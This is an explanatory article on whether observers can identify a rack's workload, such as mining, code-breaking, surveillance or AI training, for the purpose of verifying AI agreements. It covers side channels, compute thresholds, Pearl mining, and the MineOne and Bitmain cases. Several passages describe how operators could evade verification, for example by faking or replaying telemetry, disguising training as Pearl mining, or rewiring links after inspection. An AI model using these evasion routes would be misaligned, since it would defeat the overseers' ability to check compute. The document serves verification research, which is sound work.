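# Can an Outside Observer Tell What a Server Rack Is Running?

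## The observer, the rack and the work it does

A server rack is a metal frame that holds a stack of computers, along with their switches, cables and power supplies. A large data centre has thousands of racks, doing work that ranges from payroll to weather forecasting. A rack's appearance shows very little about that work. Someone who wants to know whether a particular rack is mining cryptocurrency, breaking encryption, spying on people or training an artificial intelligence (AI) model needs other evidence, and often cannot trust the people who run the machines.

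An outside observer can often identify the chips, sometimes the kind of computation, and rarely its purpose. Much of the difficulty comes from programmable chips, which do innocent and suspect work equally well.

The question has come up in both national security and AI governance. *China Hawks Dig In to Bitcoin Mining* (The Wire China, 2025) reports that US national security hawks have turned their attention to Chinese involvement in bitcoin mining, despite little evidence that anyone can direct the machines to harmful ends. AI governance researchers ask because some laws and proposed treaties attach duties or limits to large AI training runs, and enforcing those limits requires recognising such runs.

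### The parts of a rack

Every server has at least one central processing unit (CPU), a general-purpose chip that runs the operating system and distributes work. In racks built for heavy computation, other chips do most of the arithmetic. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a programmable chip that does many calculations at once. AI, some mining, password guessing, graphics and scientific simulation all use GPUs. A mining ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) can compute only one mining function, which is why the type of chip matters so much to an inspector.

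Memory holds the program and data that the processor is currently using. High-end GPUs have their own memory, and NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes. Network links connect the chips inside a server, and they connect servers to each other through switches that are usually in the same rack or the next one. Power supplies convert the building's electricity into the low voltages that chips need. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, so the rack also needs fans, or pipes that carry liquid past the chips.

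A rack that serves a chatbot at noon and renders a film at midnight uses the same chips, cables and cooling pipes for both. The program changes how hard each part works and how that varies over time. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself. They collected nine readings from NVIDIA GPUs: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction on the link to the rest of the server. They logged these once a second through 1,404 runs of 162 different programs on nine models of GPU. Most of the runs were AI, but the same range of GPUs also mined cryptocurrency, simulated the motion of bodies under gravity, rendered graphics and sat idle.

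Even the power draw is partly independent of the program. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, modelled a data centre's consumption and scaled the model to a single accelerator board. They assigned 250 watts to fixed overhead and a peak of about 850 watts on top of that to the work. On those figures, a busy board's consumption depends mostly on what it is doing, which gives an observer something to measure. A side channel is a physical by-product of computing, such as current, heat or radio emission, that carries information about the work.

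### Mining, code-breaking and surveillance

A machine's workload is the program or set of programs it is running, together with the data they run on.

Mining cryptocurrency means computing a hash function repeatedly until the result meets a target. A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length that nobody can predict without computing it. A bitcoin miner takes a summary of recent payments, adds an arbitrary number, hashes the two together and checks whether the result falls below the target. If it does not, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. No attempt depends on any other, so bitcoin mining needs very little memory and hardly any network traffic, and it can run at full load for months. The designers of some other cryptocurrencies chose functions that need a lot of memory, partly to keep GPUs competitive with ASICs.

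Breaking encryption can mean one of two things. The first is guessing, where the attacker tries keys or passwords until one works. Whether this is feasible depends on the number of possibilities and how fast the attacker can test them. An eight-character password drawn from the 95 printable characters on a keyboard has 95^8 possibilities, or about 6.6 × 10^15, and a machine that tests 100 billion a second can try them all in about 18 hours. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^20 guesses a second, the search would take some 100 billion years, so attackers who guess target passwords rather than well-made keys. Guessing can look a lot like mining, because an attacker who has stolen a list of hashed passwords also repeatedly hashes candidates and compares the results.

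The other way to break a cipher is to solve the mathematical problem behind it. Many systems rest on a problem that is easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number or deriving a private key from its public key. Such an attack may involve long algebraic calculations on large tables of numbers, which makes it more like scientific computing than guessing.

Surveillance software collects or analyses data about people. Collection mostly means copying and storing material such as messages, call records and camera footage. Analysis means searching that material, transcribing speech, matching faces or listing who knows whom. Of the three workloads in the question, only surveillance is defined by its purpose, which many ordinary calculations can serve. Mining is a particular calculation, and code-breaking is a small family of calculations.

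### Training and inference

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the parameters, and inference runs the finished model to produce outputs.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides each training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs the model on a batch of examples and measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. In the backward pass, it calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In the optimizer update, it changes the parameters accordingly. Inference has only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp think the update is the easiest phase to recognise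 from outside, because they expect memory speed to limit it, leaving the processor comparatively quiet.

Training a large model takes many GPUs at once, which adds a second rhythm. Each GPU processes its own share, then all of them stop to exchange results, and the next step has to wait for the slowest. Power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they communicate. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, this cycle repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. They let the rate drift because overheating chips and congested links slow real runs for seconds to hours. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data, has the same cycle but repeats it more slowly.

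Inference with a language model has two phases, called prefill and decode. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Prefill is brief, keeps the arithmetic units busy and draws more power than decode, which takes longer. A commercial service answers many people at once and adds or drops requests at every step, so the mix of work keeps changing and, in Kimpson and colleagues' model, no steady rhythm emerges. Inference therefore differs physically from training, whatever the model is used for.

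### Where the observer stands

The operator controls the machines and provides a declaration of which workloads ran, where and for how long. The verifier checks that declaration without trusting it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into confirming that declared uses are what the operator says they are and confirming that there are no undeclared uses.

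They sort the possible evidence by source: features built into chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence work, with satellite images as a weaker supplement. Sorting by where the observer stands is more useful to someone asking about a particular rack, because that determines which of these sources they can use.

An observer outside the fence never enters the machine room. They may have satellite images, purchase records, or radio emissions that escape the building. They may also have readings from a meter on the site's supply cable, although someone has to give permission to install it. The meter produces a single series of readings that combines the power used by every job in the building.

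An observer who may only look around the room can walk the aisles, read labels, count machines and follow cables, but may not attach a device or log in. Most visitors on a tour are in this position, as is an inspector whose hosts have agreed to very limited access.

An observer in the room can measure the machines' activity with independent instruments and keep control of them. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and took ten million readings a second. They could usually tell training from inference, and both from non-AI work, using only the current.

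An observer in the remaining position has access to software or records, including telemetry, logs, bills and, at the extreme, the code and data themselves. A whistleblower can give an outsider this access second-hand. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies that rent out computing power already have most of the information needed to tell whether a customer's workload is large-scale training or inference, and how much computing it used. Finding out finer details, such as what data went into a model or whether the customer ran a given safety test, currently requires direct access to the customer's code and data.

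More access does not always give a verifier better evidence. Telemetry is more detailed than anything visible from outside the site, but it reaches the verifier through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. A cloud company checking on a tenant is less exposed to this risk, because the company, not the tenant, runs the host machine. A government checking on the cloud company is fully exposed, because the company controls the software that reports the readings.

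### Hardware, computation and purpose

Asking what a rack is running can mean asking which hardware it is, which kind of computation it is doing, or what the computation is for. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer the next.

An inspector examining a rack of H200s that is transcribing speech can read the chip model off a label or an invoice. Measurements of current may show that the chips are doing inference. But the program, the chips and the pattern of current could be identical whether the rack is writing subtitles for a television company or transcripts of tapped telephone calls. Which of these it is doing depends on where the recordings came from and who reads the result.

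The purpose of a computation can also belong to a different category from the computation itself. The Blaze's *Bitcoin price plummets as NSA warns* (2026) reported that in December 2026 American security agencies said AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Racks that run an AI model on mathematical problems are doing inference by any physical measure, but their output may be a way to break a cipher. An observer who correctly ruled out password guessing on those machines would have learned little about whether they were used for code-breaking.

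### Why rules on AI depend on the answers

Baker and colleagues argue that states may be unwilling to restrain their own AI development if they cannot tell whether rivals are doing the same, because doing so alone could leave them worse off. Domestic regulators face a milder version of this problem with companies.

The best-known rule of this kind is US Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on certain AI models, including how they protected the training process and how the models performed in safety tests. Until the Secretary settled on better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such operations are usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers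 with fractional parts. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

The order contained two other thresholds, which depended on outside evidence in different ways. One covered computing clusters, whatever they were running, if their machines were in a single data centre, were joined by links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. An inspector could check much of this from the hardware, even with the power switched off. A cluster of exactly that size would need 11.6 days at full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations, or 23 days at half speed, but establishing whether it spent those days on training would require evidence about the kind of computation. The other threshold, for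 models trained mainly on biological sequence data, was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than 10^26. It depended on what the data were about, which an observer could not determine from the chips or the type of workload.

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A later federal order, number 14409 of June 2026, sets up a voluntary review and selects models by their ability in cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 10^26 threshold remains in state law in California, New York and Illinois, and the European Union's AI Act has a lower one of 10^25, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Under California's act, in force since January 2026, developers are trusted to disclose their own practices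 and government bodies have the power to verify what they say. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) takes its title from this approach. To confirm from outside that a developer had stayed below the threshold, an official would need to know how many chips were training, how fast they ran and for how long.

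## What inspecting the hardware settles and what it leaves open

An inspector who finds a room full of bitcoin miners knows nearly everything about what they compute, whereas a room full of GPUs mainly shows how much computing the operator could do. This is because engineers design the two kinds of chip differently.

### Chips that do one job

A bitcoin ASIC works on block headers, which are 80 bytes long and contain a version number, the previous block's hash, a summary of the new payments, the time, the target and an arbitrary number called the nonce. For each attempt, the chip applies the SHA-256 hash function twice and compares the result with the target. A current machine makes about 200 trillion attempts a second. The circuits are built to perform only this sequence, so nobody can load a different program into the chip.

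The machine cannot read encrypted messages, even though it does so much cryptography. Hashing uses no key and cannot be reversed, whereas decrypting a message requires different operations and the right key. Attacks on public-key systems such as RSA need arithmetic on numbers hundreds of digits long, which a hashing circuit cannot do. The machine cannot even be used to guess passwords that a website stored as SHA-256 hashes. The attacker would have to feed in arbitrary text and compare each result with a particular stored value, but the chip accepts only input in the format of a block header and reports only outputs below the target.

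The chip leaves some smaller questions open. The hardware does not show who gets the money or which currency the operator is mining, since several use double SHA-256. A currency can also change its hash function. *Draft BIP*, which bitcoin developer Luke Dashjr posted to a mailing list in November 2026, sets out the rules of a breakaway version of bitcoin that uses the hash function BLAKE2b. Owners can't reconfigure existing bitcoin ASICs to mine it.

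The control board leaves more room for doubt. Every mining machine has one. It is a small general-purpose computer, usually running Linux, that fetches work over the internet, passes it to the hashing chips and sets the fan speed. It can run any software that fits. A malicious program there could probe other computers on the local network, relay someone else's traffic or switch the miner off on command, so a teardown of machines from Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, has to cover this board as well as the hashing chips. But the board's processor is about as powerful as one in a home router or a cheap phone, which is far too weak to train a large AI model, and it uses a few watts in a machine that draws about 3,500. An inspector who has identified the hashing chips has therefore accounted for almost all of the site's computing power, but not for everything the control boards might be doing.

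Code-breakers have built single-purpose machines too. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, built one to show that the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) was too weak. DES has a 56-bit key, so there are about 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys. The machine had more than 1,500 custom chips, cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could try every key in about nine days. Each search circuit decrypted a piece of the message with a candidate key and checked whether the result was plausible text. An ordinary PC assigned ranges of keys to the circuits and double-checked the promising ones. In July 1998 the machine won a public contest by finding the key in 56 hours.

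From the aisle, that machine would have looked much like a bitcoin mine: rows of identical boards controlled by an ordinary computer. An inspector would have to identify the chip to tell them apart. The chip's markings help if they are accurate, but if they might not be, someone has to open a sample and examine its circuits. Even then, the inspector learns only what operation the chip performs, not why someone is running it. The foundation ran its machine to discredit an encryption standard, and an intelligence agency could have used an identical one to read people's mail.

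### Chips that run any program

A GPU has no fixed sequence of this kind. The server's CPU copies a program and its data into the GPU's memory, starts the program, and can replace both a few seconds or minutes later. An inspector can learn the GPU's maximum memory and speed from its model, but not much more.

Even a card's maximum speed can change. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reported in October 2026 that altered firmware, the low-level software stored on the card, removed a restriction NVIDIA had put on its consumer GPUs. This doubled the RTX 4090's peak rate for the matrix arithmetic used in AI, so an inspector relying on the published specification would have underestimated that rate by half.

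Manufacturers could make AI hardware more like an ASIC, for example by building chips that can only do inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes such chips among the technologies whose development would have to start early. An inspector could rule out training from the chip's part number, but the chip would not show what the inference was for.

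Surveillance is the hardest use to detect by inspecting hardware, because tracking a crowd needs no special machine and little of an ordinary one's capacity. A face-matching program turns a photograph into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, and measures how close that list is to others it made earlier. A phone does this to check a face against its owner's, and a police system does it to check faces from street cameras against a database of millions. Comparing two lists takes about a thousand operations, so checking one face against ten million takes about 10^10 operations, which an H200 could do in a few thousandths of a second.

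As with transcribed speech, the purpose depends on where the material comes from and who receives the results. An inspector might learn some of that by following a cable to a camera or reading a contract.

### When AI research is code-breaking

Code-breaking used to be easier to identify from the hardware, because a serious attempt needed either a purpose-built machine or a conspicuously large number of computers doing little else. AI models have made hardware a weaker clue. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave more detail on the discoveries that American security agencies had mentioned. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and withheld their methods.

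The statement does not mention hardware. Large models normally run on GPUs or similar AI chips, so the racks involved probably looked like those used for any chatbot.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic had published in July, describes similar work more fully. Anthropic's researchers gave a team of AI agents access to published papers, the programming language Python and a mathematics package called Sage. The agents looked for flaws in HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. In about 60 hours they found a symmetry that reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. In another project, Claude produced about a billion tokens and found a faster attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, that was weakened by using only seven of its ten rounds.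 Neither result affects systems in use.

Each project cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers, less than half the cost of the DES machine even before adjusting for inflation. Anthropic doesn't say which chips it used. Judging by its description, most of the computation was inference, a model reading and writing text, with some experiments as well.

An attack found through such research may need very little hardware. The same model found a way to break a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that has 24 rounds in its full form. Anthropic reports that the attack recovers a key within hours on a desktop computer, so an attacker using it would not need the hall full of key-searching machines that an inspector might look for.

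### Mining with the arithmetic of AI

A GPU running a conventional mining program does different arithmetic from one running an AI model, but mining the cryptocurrency Pearl uses the same kind. Pearl miners earn coins by multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and matrix multiplication is most of the computation in both training and inference. The developers call this "proof of useful work" because a single calculation is meant to both earn coins and produce an AI result.

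The mathematics comes from Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*. A miner chooses two matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. They might be part of an AI model and a batch of its inputs. The software then derives two matrices of noise, E and F, from A, B and a fresh random seed, which stops the miner from preparing the answer in advance. It multiplies the noisy versions and afterwards subtracts the effect of the noise:

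AB = (A + E)(B + F) − AF − E(B + F)

If the noise were completely random, the subtraction would take two more full multiplications, and mining would triple the computation needed for the useful work. Komargodski and Weinstein avoid this by building E and F from much thinner matrices, with only r columns or rows. The subtraction then takes on the order of n²r operations, compared with n³ for the main multiplication. For n = 40,000, a size they give for large language models, and r = 128, n²r is about a three-hundredth of n³.

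The computer does the main multiplication in small blocks and hashes the intermediate results as it goes. A low enough hash wins coins, as in bitcoin. The scheme is secure if nobody can produce those intermediate results much faster than by doing the full calculation. Komargodski and Weinstein conjecture that this holds even when A and B are all zeros, since the noise alone makes the work hard.

That property keeps the lottery fair, but it also gives a miner who multiplies meaningless numbers the same chance of winning as one who runs a real model. In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) reports that Pearl's software checks that the multiplication is correct and that the entries lie between −64 and 64, but not where the matrices came from. Basu wrote a miner that used only random numbers, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its results, 3 from an NVIDIA GPU and 41 from an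 AMD one.

Basu also examined the most common mining program and found no text strings associated with AI software. The program used 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of GPU memory while running, but Basu would expect inference on this scale to use 16 to 40. Basu concluded that the network, equivalent to about 320,000 RTX 3090 GPUs drawing 112 megawatts, was producing no useful AI work. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because programmers can hide text strings and the survey of miners covered a single pool with about a fifth of the network's capacity. But miners' incentives support it, since Basu estimates that running a real model alongside the mining program would cut their earnings by 10 to 30%.

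Pearl is still running. *Pearl 區塊鏈整合 AI 推論 挖礦獎勵透過 PoUW 模式提供算力* (方, 2026) reported in September that the main network had opened on 27 April 2026 and that most of its computing was still going into unpaid work rather than inference that customers paid for. The exchange Kraken began trading the coin in November. As of 5 December, Edubourse's *Pearl (PEARL)* (2026) called the usefulness of the work an open question and mentioned planned updates to address it.

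If Pearl works as intended, an operator could declare a hall of GPUs a Pearl mine and show the coins as proof. The coins would be good evidence that the GPUs had multiplied many matrices, but a verifier could not tell from them whether those matrices belonged to an AI model in training. Pearl's original version used 8-bit whole numbers, which are more common in inference. 方 reports that in September the developers published a version for FP8, an 8-bit format with fractional parts that some companies also use for training. A rule that exempted mining would be unsafe if it covered Pearl, though it would be safe for bitcoin ASICs. No source describes anyone hiding a training run this way.

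The rush to mine Pearl also showed how quickly GPUs can be switched to different work without anyone touching the hardware. After the popular mining program came out on 15 May, the share of cheaper GPUs in use on the rental site vast.ai rose from 57% to 94%, by Basu's figures. Basu also cites a miner who moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl.

### A walk through the machine room

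An inspector with a torch, a notebook and permission to read labels can still rule out a good deal.

| What the inspector checks | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Heavy computing other than mining, if the chips are bitcoin ASICs | Almost any task, if they are GPUs |
| Chip count and serial numbers | A job too large for those chips in the time available; removal of chips since the last visit | Chips elsewhere that share the job |
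| Links between chips | Efficient training of a large model, if the links are slow | Mining, password guessing, smaller models |
| Cooling | More machines at full load than the equipment can cool | What the machines compute |
| Storage | A large archive of video or recordings | Live analysis, text archives, training |
| Outside cables | Live service to distant users, if there is no other connection | Data that someone carries in or out on disks |
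| Hidden rooms | Undeclared machines on the site | Undeclared machines somewhere else |

The chip count is the most useful of these for rules with a computing threshold. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. At full theoretical speed, a thousand of them would need just over three years to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations, or about half that in an 8-bit format. An inspector who counts a thousand can therefore be confident that the room will not cross the threshold on its own this year. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so a treaty may have to cover fairly small data centres.

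Serial numbers let the inspector match each chip to a purchase record or registry and notice if any have been removed since the last visit. But a heat sink usually covers the number on the chip, and labels are easy to fake. An inspector who reads the number electronically has to trust the operator's software, unless they bring a separate machine to read it.

Links matter because chips training a model together have to exchange updates to it. In the simplest arrangement, every copy of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has to send and receive about two terabytes at each step, which would take nearly half an hour over a link of 10 gigabits a second. Sending out a million tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, would use less than a hundredth of that link's capacity. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference in traffic by giving a group of 128 chips fast links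 to each other and a very slow one to everything else, enough to send out answers but too slow for efficient training with other groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. However, training methods that exchange data less often would narrow the difference, and an operator can replug cables after the inspector leaves.

Cooling capacity limits how many machines can run at once. Kimpson and colleagues used a peak of about 1,100 watts for one accelerator board. At that figure, a plant that can remove one megawatt of heat could keep about 900 boards fully busy. Cooling capacity does not show whether those boards are running a chatbot or a cipher search.

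Inspecting storage is better for ruling out some kinds of surveillance than for ruling out training. Ten thousand cameras that each send four megabits a second fill about 13 petabytes in a month, which takes more than 400 of today's large disks, and an inspector would notice that many. The 17 trillion tokens of text used to train a model at the 10^26 threshold would take up about 70 terabytes, which fits on a few disks, and the operator could also stream the text in from elsewhere. Call records and messages are just as compact.

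Servers in a room without an outside data connection can't track a crowd in real time or serve customers in another city. A bitcoin mine also needs a connection, but only a modest one. To rule out a connection, the inspector has to follow each cable to its end and look for antennas.

An inspector can look for hidden rooms by comparing the building's interior and exterior measurements. The electrical equipment provides another check. If the transformers and cables could supply ten megawatts and the visible machines need four, the operator should explain the other six. The explanation may be innocent, since operators often build in spare capacity.

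These inspections show the state of the site on the day of the visit. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors leave security cameras behind, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. The cameras can show that nobody has removed a server, but not that somebody has loaded a different program. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin such inspections immediately if they agreed to allow access.

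### Lessons from arms control

Inspectors of other technologies have faced the same problem. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two properties of the underlying technology to explain why some weapons are easier to limit than others. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors need to look more closely. The second is integration, or how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. When it is high, a close look will expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Arms control is hardest when distinguishability is low and integration is high.

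*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts a comparison of missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in one place and is easy to recognise. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may hold many commercial secrets. Daley puts large AI clusters uneasily between the two. They are conspicuous and need a lot of power, cooling and specialised chips, but one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and the military.

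The concepts of distinguishability and integration fit data centres fairly well if they are applied to particular machines rather than to computing as a whole. A bitcoin mine is highly distinguishable and barely integrated with anything, so an inspector can learn what matters without seeing much else. A GPU cluster is easy to recognise, but its chips don't show what it is used for. Inspectors face the same problem with a fermenter, but it may be worse with a cluster because changing the task leaves no physical residue, as it can in a fermenter's tank.

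Vaynman and Volpe's analysis fits AI less well in other respects. They distinguish military from civilian use, while many AI rules set a threshold for the size of a training run, which a company can cross with a wholly commercial product. Distinguishability also depends on the observer's instruments. Training and inference look alike to someone standing in the aisle, but Gargiulo and Kulp could usually tell them apart with a current probe. Engineers can also deliberately make a cluster easier to classify, for example by putting slow links between groups of chips, or harder to classify, as Pearl does.

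Integration is harder to remove through engineering. Daley points out that a monitor confirming that a run stayed below a threshold might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and how busy the machines were. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. An operator could move sensitive work to a separate building, but would then have to persuade the inspector that nothing prohibited was happening there.

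A complete shutdown is much easier to inspect than a limit on what the machines may run, since idle racks are cool and quiet and draw little power. David (in Somerville) (2026), who does not claim to be an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a summary of recent research, that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Hospitals, banks and everyone else with work on the same machines would have to move it elsewhere or do without it.

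## Field cases: suspected spying at mining sites, and hidden work that was found out

In May 2024 President Biden ordered the Chinese-owned operator of a bitcoin mine in Cheyenne, Wyoming, to remove its equipment and sell the land. The government chose to shut the mine down rather than limit its operations. In its official explanation, the government did not claim that anyone had found spying at the mine.

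### The mine beside the missile base

Chinese nationals owned most of the operator, MineOne. In June 2022 it bought about 12 acres of empty land from a local development organisation. The plot was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which controls nuclear-armed Minuteman III missiles, and next to a Microsoft data centre that had done work for the Pentagon. MineOne also bought a second site in the city, called Campstool. According to *CFIUS Authority and History* (Lower, 2024), a memorandum for the Wyoming legislature, the local utility agreed to supply up to 45 megawatts at first and 75 later. The initial 45 megawatts would run nearly 13,000 mining machines at 3,500 watts each.

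In August 2022 Microsoft sent a 16-page report on the neighbouring mine to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases for national security risks. Microsoft warned that the mine could let China "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations". *Feds Cite National Security Concerns Over Wyo. Bitcoin Miners* (Wolfson, 2023) includes a more cautious passage: "Microsoft has no direct indications of malicious activities by this entity." The company was raising a possibility, based on the mine's computing power and the presence of an unknown number of Chinese nationals so close to the data centre and the base.

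The first of those reasons is weak. Bitcoin ASICs can only mine, and even a hall of programmable chips would gain little from being near a missile base, since it could process stolen data just as well on another continent. Collecting the data does require being nearby. A mine would be reasonable cover for pointing an antenna at the base, filming its gates or watching who comes and goes, because it has a fence, a large power supply, an internet connection and staff with a reason to be there at night. An inspector looking for such spying would learn more from the roof and the cables than from the mining machines.

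MineOne had not told CFIUS about the purchase. The committee's staff, who also look for unreported deals, began investigating after a tip from the public. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that the tip came from Microsoft. In a CFIUS review, officials use an analysis from the intelligence agencies to weigh the threat from the buyer, the vulnerability of what it is buying and the possible consequences. Lower gives the time limits as 45 days for the review, another 45 for an investigation and 15 for the president's decision. In this case, 21 months passed between the tip and the president's order.

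During those months MineOne fell out with Bison Blockchain, the American company it had hired to run the sites. Bison sued for breach of contract and later added Bitmain, which makes mining machines, to the case. Bison alleged that Chinese nationals and temporary workers had replaced it as the operator by the end of 2022. A Bison spokesman told Wolfson it was no coincidence that the mine was close to military bases and data centres. Bison was seeking $22 million, so it had a reason to make its opponents look sinister. It had also helped to build the mine and might have noticed strange equipment there, but the complaint, as Lower summarises it, describes a business takeover and mentions no such equipment.

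Li Jiaming, president of Bit Origin, one of the companies involved, told the Times that investors chose the site because they had secured an electricity supply there. The contract with the utility supports this, and cheap power is the usual reason for choosing a mining site, but neither rules out a second motive. The Times found no direct link between the owners and the Chinese government or Communist Party, though it did find that a subsidiary gave a party guesthouse as its address.

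President Biden issued the order on 13 May 2024. The Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne* (2024) gives two grounds: the closeness of a foreign-owned mine to a strategic missile base, and the presence of specialised, foreign-sourced equipment "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities". Both concern what the owners might be able to do from the site, and the statement reports no observed spying. The law did not require any, because a president may block a deal on credible evidence that a foreign owner might act to impair national security. Officials may have had classified evidence of something worse, but nobody outside the government can count that as a finding.

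The terms also suggest that ownership and location mattered more than the computation. Mancuso, Hague and Schenck report in *4 Takeaways From Biden's Crypto Mining Divestment Order* that MineOne had 90 days to remove the equipment and 120 days to sell. Five days before the order, MineOne had agreed to sell both Cheyenne sites to CleanSpark, an American company that intended to keep mining bitcoin there. The order did not cover Campstool, which Mancuso and colleagues presume was outside the committee's jurisdiction because it is nearly nine miles from the base. Bitcoin mining could continue at both sites, including the one where the government had found an unacceptable risk under MineOne's ownership.

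CFIUS can allow a risky purchase if the buyer accepts conditions, but only when the conditions are "effective, verifiable, and monitorable". The Treasury Department said that the committee could not reach such an agreement with MineOne. It did not explain why, but one official hinted that the company had been slow or incomplete in providing information, which suggests that the obstacle was not purely technical. The remedy is far easier to check than a promise of good behaviour. The order gave the committee the right to inspect the property and MineOne's books. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a building is empty, but checking that thousands of machines and the people tending them never collect intelligence would require permanent monitoring.

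Some people in the bitcoin industry doubted the whole story. The investor Nic Carter, quoted in *Move over, TikTok* (Schwartz, 2024), thought it more likely that rival data centres wanted to "cast aspersions" on the miners than that China was spying with ASICs. Carter is right that an ASIC would be a strange tool for spying, but offers no evidence about the rivals' motives and does not address spying with antennas or through people. In *President Biden just shut down a Chinese crypto miner in Wyoming* (Rowe, 2024), Anita Nikolich, who studies Chinese ownership of American mines, describes the order as part of a wider response to hostile activity in critical infrastructure and to foreign purchases of nearby land, not as an attack on mining in particular.

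As far as the public record shows, the deciding evidence was a deed, a list of shareholders and a map, none of which came from the machines.

### Taking Bitmain's machines apart

On 21 November 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Department of Homeland Security had been leading an inquiry called Operation Red Sunset into whether someone could remotely manipulate Bitmain's mining machines to spy or to damage the power grid. The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025) summarises the account, which came from a US official and six other people familiar with the inquiry. Investigators stopped machines at American ports and, this time, inspected their chips and firmware. They also looked into possible evasion of tariffs and import taxes. The officials would not tell Bloomberg what they had found.

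Four months earlier, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) had stated as fact that Bitmain staff in China could control the machines remotely. The senators estimated that each mining facility holds 10,000 machines, and called their presence near sensitive bases "an unacceptable risk". They told the intelligence agencies to help shut down any Chinese mine that threatened national security. Their evidence for remote control was a passage in the October 2023 New York Times article, which said that researchers had found back doors and that Bitmain had confirmed one discovered in 2017.

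That back door did exist, and Bitcoin users found it in April 2017 by reading firmware code that Bitmain had published. They called it Antbleed, after the company's Antminer machines. Every few minutes, the control board contacted a server that Bitmain controlled and sent identifying details, including its serial number. If the server returned the word "false", the machine stopped mining. The board did not check that the reply came from Bitmain, so anyone who could redirect the connection could also have stopped the machine. Owners could disable the feature by blocking the server's address. Bitmain said it had meant to let customers switch off stolen machines. According to Torpey, in *Homeland Security Is Reportedly Probing Bitcoin Mining Giant Bitmain*, the company denied any malicious purpose and eventually removed the code.

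Antbleed gave Bitmain a switch and an inventory of machines, but it did not turn a miner into a listening device and could not make the hashing chips do other work. It is therefore much better evidence for the fear about the grid than for the fear about spying. Disturbing a power grid with a mine requires no secret computation. The machines can mine normally for years until somebody switches them all off, or on, at a bad moment, so measuring their workload beforehand would not reveal the threat.

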